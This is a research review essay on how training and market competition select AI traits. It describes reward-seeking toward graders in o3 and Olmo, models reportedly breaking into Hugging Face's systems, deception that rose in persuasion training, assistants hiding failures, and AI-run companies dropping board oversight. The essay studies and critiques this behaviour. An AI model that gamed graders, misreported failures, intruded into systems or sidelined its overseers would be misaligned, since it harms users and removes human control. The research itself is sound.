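These experiments vary a model's belief and observe its behaviour, so they are much stronger evidence than selected transcripts. They do not show whether a model seeks its grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some other aim, because both motives would produce the same result. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a given type of situation, since a model might reason about graders in coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation.

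### A model that did not become a reward-seeker

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) looked for the same effect in Olmo 3 but did not replicate it. Olmo's developers had published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses tasks where a program can check whether an answer is right. The experiment again used invented documents about what the grader and other authorities prefer.

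*tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* found that training did affect how often Olmo models mention that somebody may be evaluating them. They almost never did so during pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. These mentions became common when the models learned from example answers, dropped sharply when they learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and increased again during RLVR. A model can therefore become more aware of evaluation without becoming more inclined to side with the grader.

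Several differences could explain why the o3 and Olmo results differ. The o3 study followed one model through a long training run at a leading company, while the Olmo study compared Olmo before and after a single stage of training. If Olmo's training was shorter or less varied, the toy model would predict less reward-seeking. Olmo may also have started with a weaker tendency to reason about graders, or it may not have learned the documents well enough to act on them.

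Comparing Olmo 3 with Olmo 3.1 could separate some of these explanations. The two share a base model and training data, but Olmo 3.1 had about three more weeks of RLVR, and its outputs mention evaluation roughly twice as often. If Olmo 3.1 also sided with the grader more, the amount of training would be the likely cause.

Two days after the Olmo result appeared, Meinke wrote that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. He cited an incident in which models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Training had surely never rewarded that particular action, so he argued that the models arrived at it by pursuing a high score. This is plausible, but the incident lacks the comparison that made the o3 study informative.

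The o3 results show that reinforcement learning can make a model more reward-seeking even when nobody intends it. The Olmo result is weaker evidence, from one small project, but it counts against the idea that any amount of reinforcement learning has this effect. The claim that variety makes the difference still rests mainly on theory, because neither study changed the variety of training while keeping everything else the same.

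### Whether a model's choices fit one utility function

A reward-seeker does not have to be a coherent maximizer. It may seek reward only in coding tasks and may behave in opposite ways for two graders with opposite preferences.

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues measured coherence more directly in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They asked language models which of two described outcomes they preferred, repeated this for many pairs, and fitted a utility to each outcome. Models do not always give the same answer, so each outcome x has an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

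P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84 percent of the time.

Larger models fitted this description better. Their preferences formed cycles in fewer than 1 percent of cases, whereas random answers about three outcomes would form a cycle 25 percent of the time. Larger models also valued a gamble closer to the average value of its possible results, as expected utility requires. The gamble comparison is a stricter test than fitting utilities to choices after the fact, because the utilities of the separate outcomes must predict the utility of the gamble.

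Critics doubt that such answers reveal stable preferences. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that the cultural preferences of leading models changed considerably with the format of the questions. If a small change in wording reverses a choice, a utility function fitted to one wording may predict little beyond the model's answers to that questionnaire.

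The forced choice also hides any preferential gaps of the kind Thornley described, because the model cannot decline to choose. Researchers could look for these gaps by slightly improving one option and checking whether the model still chooses each option about half the time.

Models' stated preferences also differ from their actions. When Mazeika and colleagues gave models open-ended decisions, the largest models picked the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. That is well above chance if there were several options, but far from consistently maximizing utility.

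The study also does not show that selection produced the consistency. It compared models of different sizes, and larger models learn more from human writing, which contains many consistent opinions, so the consistency may have come from that writing. Consistency can also appear without any reward for good performance. Zhong found that the small models that chose their own rewards ended up largely self-consistent, although they differed greatly from one another.

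### Whether models fail consistently on longer tasks

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, measures a different kind of coherence. A model that consistently pursues the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, while a model without a stable goal should fail in different ways. Hägele and colleagues gave models the same task repeatedly and divided the error into bias, which is the same in every attempt, and variance, which changes between attempts:

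incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose two models are each wrong 20 percent of the time on a set of 100 questions. One is always wrong on the same 20 questions. All of its error is bias, so its incoherence is 0. The other has a 20 percent chance of getting each question wrong. Its squared bias is 0.2² = 0.04 and its variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so its incoherence is 80 percent.

Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent as models spent longer reasoning and acting, in every task and leading model they measured. The effect of model size depended on the experiment, and in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. They conclude that scale alone is unlikely to eliminate incoherence, and they expect failures on hard tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

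Their measure has limits as evidence about goals. High bias can come from missing knowledge rather than a goal, as when a model always gives the same wrong date for a battle. An agent with a fixed goal can also have high variance if it is unsure how to reach the goal. Because incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, it can rise while a model becomes more reliable. If the second model's failure rate fell from 20 to 5 percent on every question, its incoherence would rise from 80 to 95 percent.

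A process around the model can also remove much of the variance. Averaging five independent attempts would cut the second model's variance from 0.16 to 0.032 without changing its bias, lowering its incoherence to 44 percent. This works only if the attempts can be combined, which is difficult for irreversible actions.

*Utility Engineering* and *The Hot Mess of AI* are compatible, because a model can answer short questions consistently and still act incoherently in a long task. Long tasks matter more for the selection argument because, according to coherence arguments, losses come from actions that work against each other. The evidence so far does not support the prediction that models become steadily more coherent in their actions as they become more capable.

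It does not refute the prediction either, because neither study isolates reinforcement learning from the rest of training or varies how much a model loses by being inconsistent. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, scoring one on each choice separately and the other on the combined result of several choices, and then compare how consistently they choose in new situations.

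## Competition and interaction among deployed AI systems

Customers choose which AI models to buy, competitors imitate the ones that sell, and investors fund successors to those models. Selection can therefore continue after training ends, acting on whole products rather than on traits within one model, much as it acts on firms.

Experiments with deployed AI agents can show whether a group of agents moves in a direction that nobody chose, such as towards deception. Unlike the experiments with random traders, they cannot show whether a system of aimless parts can optimize, because each agent pursues a task that somebody gave it, such as buying a meal or selling a phone case.

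### Which AI products spread

Hendrycks argues that deployed AI systems meet all three conditions for natural selection. They vary, because companies, armies and individuals adapt them to different needs. They retain features of earlier systems, and they succeed unequally, because users adopt some more than others. Web browsers went through a similar process. Internet Explorer lost its users to better browsers even though Microsoft had built it into its own products. Microsoft then based its replacement, Edge, on the same technology as the rival browser Chrome.

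Hendrycks lists traits besides usefulness that could help an AI system spread, even if the system doesn't intend to. It might seem more useful than it is, gain influence over its users, or become so entangled in a company's work that nobody wants to switch it off. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break the law, so Hendrycks expects it to do better.

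Selection need not favour harmful traits, because people choose which versions of AI systems to release, much as breeders choose which animals to breed, and breeders have produced tame animals. Hendrycks replies to this objection that developers also compete, so careful ones may lose business to careless ones. Developers can choose freely only if buyers or regulators let careful ones stay in business.

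Selection may also favor compliance, since most buyers want an assistant that follows instructions and admits its mistakes. Whether it does depends largely on what buyers can detect. Suppose two assistants each do one task a month for every user and fail a fifth of the time. One reports its failures, and 10 percent of the users who hear of a failure leave. The other hides its failures, but half of the users who discover one leave. The honest assistant loses 2 percent of its users each month, and the dishonest one loses fewer if users discover less than a fifth of its hidden failures.

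Suppose the two assistants start with equal numbers of users, and each gains new users in proportion to the number it already has. After five years, the dishonest assistant has 65 percent of all users if users discover a tenth of the hidden failures, and 13 percent if they discover half.

Hendrycks's prediction that selection will favour "selfish" AI is also weaker than it sounds. He says that an AI system that automates a task and leaves somebody jobless is often behaving selfishly, whether or not it intends to. By that standard, a spreadsheet program that replaced clerks would count as selfish. The prediction could therefore come true without AI systems deceiving anyone or resisting shutdown.

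Experiments give some support to the premise that competing AI systems succeed unequally. *Market-Bench* (2026) tested 20 language models as competing retailers and found that only a few consistently increased their capital, while many roughly broke even. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) found that an AI trader's profit rises with its own capability but falls as the average capability of the group rises. Each company therefore has a reason to upgrade its AI, even if it would be no better off once every company upgrades.

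### Competing for an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether competition for approval makes language models less truthful. Two small open models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. Both models had instructions to stay truthful. Each wrote two versions of every message, and another language model, playing 20 different people, chose between them. Training then made the model more likely to write messages like the winner. In one variant, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

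El and Zou then compared the trained models with the originals on 1,024 new items per task. A larger model checked the messages for false claims. The table gives the results for the variant that used the audience's comments.

| Task | Model | Contests won against the original | Untruthful messages before | Untruthful messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 9 | 13 |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 23 | 27 |
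| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 58 | 74 |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 52 | 66 |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 17 | 49 |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 80 | 57 |

In one example, the original model's pitch for a watch case did not mention the material. The trained model wrote that the case was silicone, which the product description did not support. The gains in persuasion also held with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

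The evidence of growing dishonesty is more mixed. El and Zou report a 189 percent rise in disinformation for Qwen on social media, from 17 to 49 messages, which is too large to attribute to chance. But the sales results rest on about four extra messages per model, and Llama's social media posts became more truthful. When they also counted populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, harmful content rose in nine of ten combinations of model and measure. The abstract makes the trade-off look clearer than it was, because it pairs Llama's gain in sales from one training method with its rise in misrepresentation from the other.

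The audience saw only the messages and could not check them, so selection did not depend on whether they were true. A real customer, by contrast, can return a watch case that turns out not to be silicone. The experiment therefore resembles the case of the two assistants when users discover almost no hidden failures. For Qwen on social media, competition increased deception even though nobody asked for it.

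### How much the rules decide

If the traits of AI agents are hard to control, designers might rely on market rules instead. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, reviews how trading rules have changed from exchange floors to AI agents. She takes Gode and Sunder's result to mean that a market's structure accounts for most of its efficiency. In her view, good rules matter even more when people cannot easily tell what aims or strategies the trading software follows. But the random traders also needed the no-loss constraint, which a market cannot enforce without knowing how much each trader values the goods. AI agents would have to be given this constraint in their instructions and obey it.

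Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, tested the effect of rules directly. Four buyers valued a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The values, costs and instructions about profit stayed the same under five sets of rules:

- In a call market, everyone submits a sealed quote, and the market matches the highest bids with the lowest asks.
- In a continuous double auction, agents arrive one at a time, and each can accept a standing quote or post one.
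- In a posted-offer market, sellers set prices and buyers choose among them.
- In a posted-bid market, buyers set prices and sellers choose among them.
- In bilateral bargaining, random pairs form, and each side makes one proposal.

The table shows allocative efficiency in percent.

| Rules | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 | 88.6 |
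| Continuous double auction | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 | 71.5 |
| Posted offers | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 | 66.5 |
| Posted bids | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 | 66.2 |
| Bilateral bargaining | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 | 56.4 |
| Average | 72.7 | 81.0 | 56.9 | 68.8 | |

The averages differ by 32 points between rules and by 24 points between models. Neither the rule nor the model reliably predicts the result on its own, since Gemini did best of the four models in the call market and worst in the double auction.

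The rules also affected how buyers and sellers split the surplus. Buyers received 84 percent of it when sellers set the prices and 14 percent when buyers did. The side that set the prices got the smaller share in both cases, although nobody had told the agents to be generous.

Chupilkin did not test random traders, but we can calculate how they would do in bilateral bargaining. Even if everyone proposed their own value or cost, random pairing would limit efficiency to an average of 84 percent. If buyers instead bid at random between zero and their value, and sellers asked at random between their cost and 100, efficiency would be only about 18 percent, because each pair gets a single attempt. Much of the language models' 56 percent efficiency therefore comes from the agents' own behavior. Rules can make up for a lack of skill, as they did in Gode and Sunder's auction, but only if they give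 traders enough chances to quote.

Skilled traders can also do badly under good rules. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated Smith's first experiment with language models. The equilibrium was again six trades, and each of the five rounds allowed up to 300 turns.

| Model | Lowest efficiency in a round | Highest efficiency in a round | Average trades per round |
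|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79% | 91% | 5.5 to 6.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 83% | 3.3 to 5.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36% | 67% | 2.2 to 3.8 |

The smallest model did best. The agents usually improved on the best quote by a single cent, and GPT-5.4 rarely accepted a price until the gap between bids and asks had almost closed. If that gap starts at a dollar, closing it a cent at a time takes about 100 turns, so a round has time for only three trades. Each agent tried to maximize its own profit, but together they wasted much of the surplus. Struski and colleagues acknowledge that a longer round might have helped. They did not include random traders, which would not have held out for the last cent.

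One study, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), does have a random baseline, though it concerns prices rather than efficiency. It mixed language models with noise traders that bought or sold random amounts of an asset. Prices followed the asset's true value more closely as the share of language models rose, for all three model families tested. This baseline is easy to beat because the noise traders' orders contained no information about the asset, whereas Gode and Sunder's random bids depended on each trader's private value.

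Other results also suggest that rules are not enough. In simulated supply-chain negotiations, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that the models' capability explained about 66 percent of the variation in efficiency that the experiment produced, far more than any other factor. The most capable group reached 98.9 percent efficiency and the least capable 91.0 percent.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) examined markets in which sellers know better than customers what the customers need, as car mechanics often do. A rule that let customers verify which service they had received raised efficiency from 0.13 to 0.34 among people, but lowered it from 0.47 to 0.09 among language models with no stated objective. Aldridge seems right that rules matter a great deal, but rules that work for people may not work for AI agents.

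### Paying for speed

Microsoft researchers built a larger market in which AI agents represent both customers and businesses. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, describe versions with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, such as restaurants. Each customer wants certain dishes and features, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent searches for restaurants, exchanges messages with their agents and pays for one of the proposals. Its success depends on

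utility = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the dishes.

If the average price is $20, a suitable meal at that price gives a utility of 20, while an unsuitable one gives −20. Suppose three suitable restaurants charge $18, $20 and $22. Choosing the best gives a utility of 22, and choosing at random among the three gives 20 on average. Most of the benefit therefore comes from ruling out unsuitable restaurants.

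Bansal and colleagues compared their agents with several such baselines. With an ordinary search tool, the leading models did better than choosing at random among restaurants with the right dishes, and better than always choosing the cheapest of these. When the search tool returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

Raising the number of search results from three to 100 reduced customers' total utility by 4 percent with GPT-4o agents, 44 percent with GPT-5 agents on the minimal reasoning setting, and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4 agents. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they found.

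The agents also tended to accept the first proposal they received. Across models, they chose it between 60 and 100 percent of the time and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses would then gain more from replying quickly than from improving what they sell.

The incentive to reply first could be large. Suppose two restaurants sell the same meal for $20, and each spends $10 to make it. If the first to reply wins 80 percent of customers, it earns an average of $8 per customer and the slower one earns $2. Either would pay up to $6 per customer to be first. If both spend money on speed, neither gains an advantage, and the food is no better. Nobody would have chosen this outcome, since the customers' agents were told to find the lowest price for a suitable meal. This is still a prediction, because the businesses in the experiment could not learn or adapt.

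Stock exchanges already have a race like this. When news changes the value of a share, the fastest trader can profit from quotes that others have not yet updated, so every firm has to invest in speed. Aldridge describes a remedy by the economist Eric Budish and colleagues, in which the exchange collects all orders that arrive within a short interval and treats them as simultaneous.

An AI marketplace could likewise hold all proposals until a deadline and deliver them together. This might work well, because the leading models showed almost no preference for businesses at the top of search results. But waiting has drawbacks. When Taiwan's stock exchange switched from this kind of batching to continuous trading in 2020, the share prices of small and medium-sized companies became more efficient.

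### Processes that do not depend on who takes part

A race for speed would continue even if one of the restaurants closed and another took its place. The AI researcher Andrew Critch discusses such processes in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. They are robust because they recover from disturbances, and agent-agnostic because it matters little who carries out each step. A group walking to a restaurant is a simple example. If somebody wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and different people may lead at different times. This is close to Flint's definition of an optimizing system, except that the walkers do want to reach the restaurant.

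Critch's main example is a fictional network of companies called the production web. Companies adopt AI software that makes management decisions, and those without it fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another because they are faster. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies serve people's interests, and the companies eventually use up resources that people need to survive.

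In a second version, AI replaces engineers before managers. In a third, some banks automate to keep up with the companies. The ending is the same each time because competition favours automating whichever slow step remains. Critch compares this pressure to a control loop but advises against treating the process as an agent.

Critics objected that an AI manager loyal to its shareholders would warn them and keep using the company's wealth as they wished. On this view, the story depends on AI systems that fail to do what their owners want. Critch answered that the owners might tell the AI manager to stop consulting them, because consultation slows the company down. Every board might prefer that all companies slow down, but the boards might fail to agree to do so.

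How serious this is depends on how much consultation slows a company's growth. Suppose companies that consult their boards have 90 percent of an industry's capacity and grow by 5 percent a year. If the other companies grow by 7 percent a year, they need about 116 years to catch up. If they grow by 25 percent, they need less than 13. The first case would leave plenty of time to negotiate rules, though less if companies copied their faster rivals.

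*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends this kind of argument to the institutions a society depends on. They argue that people could gradually lose influence over these institutions through ordinary incentives, without hostile AI or any single breakthrough. For example, a government that relies on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and able to work. If most of its revenue came from automated companies, that reason would weaken, even if no official wanted to neglect anyone. Making each AI system obey its user would not solve this, because the users would still face the same incentives.

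*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose influence. That assumption is open to doubt because AI development relies on stable governments, long supply chains and customers with money to spend, which a society that neglected most of its people might struggle to provide.

Researchers could test part of Critch's argument in a simulated market. They could let AI-run companies decide how often to consult people, then remove the companies that consult least and see whether others take their place. If removing those companies led the rest to consult people more, the process would be less robust than Critch suggests.
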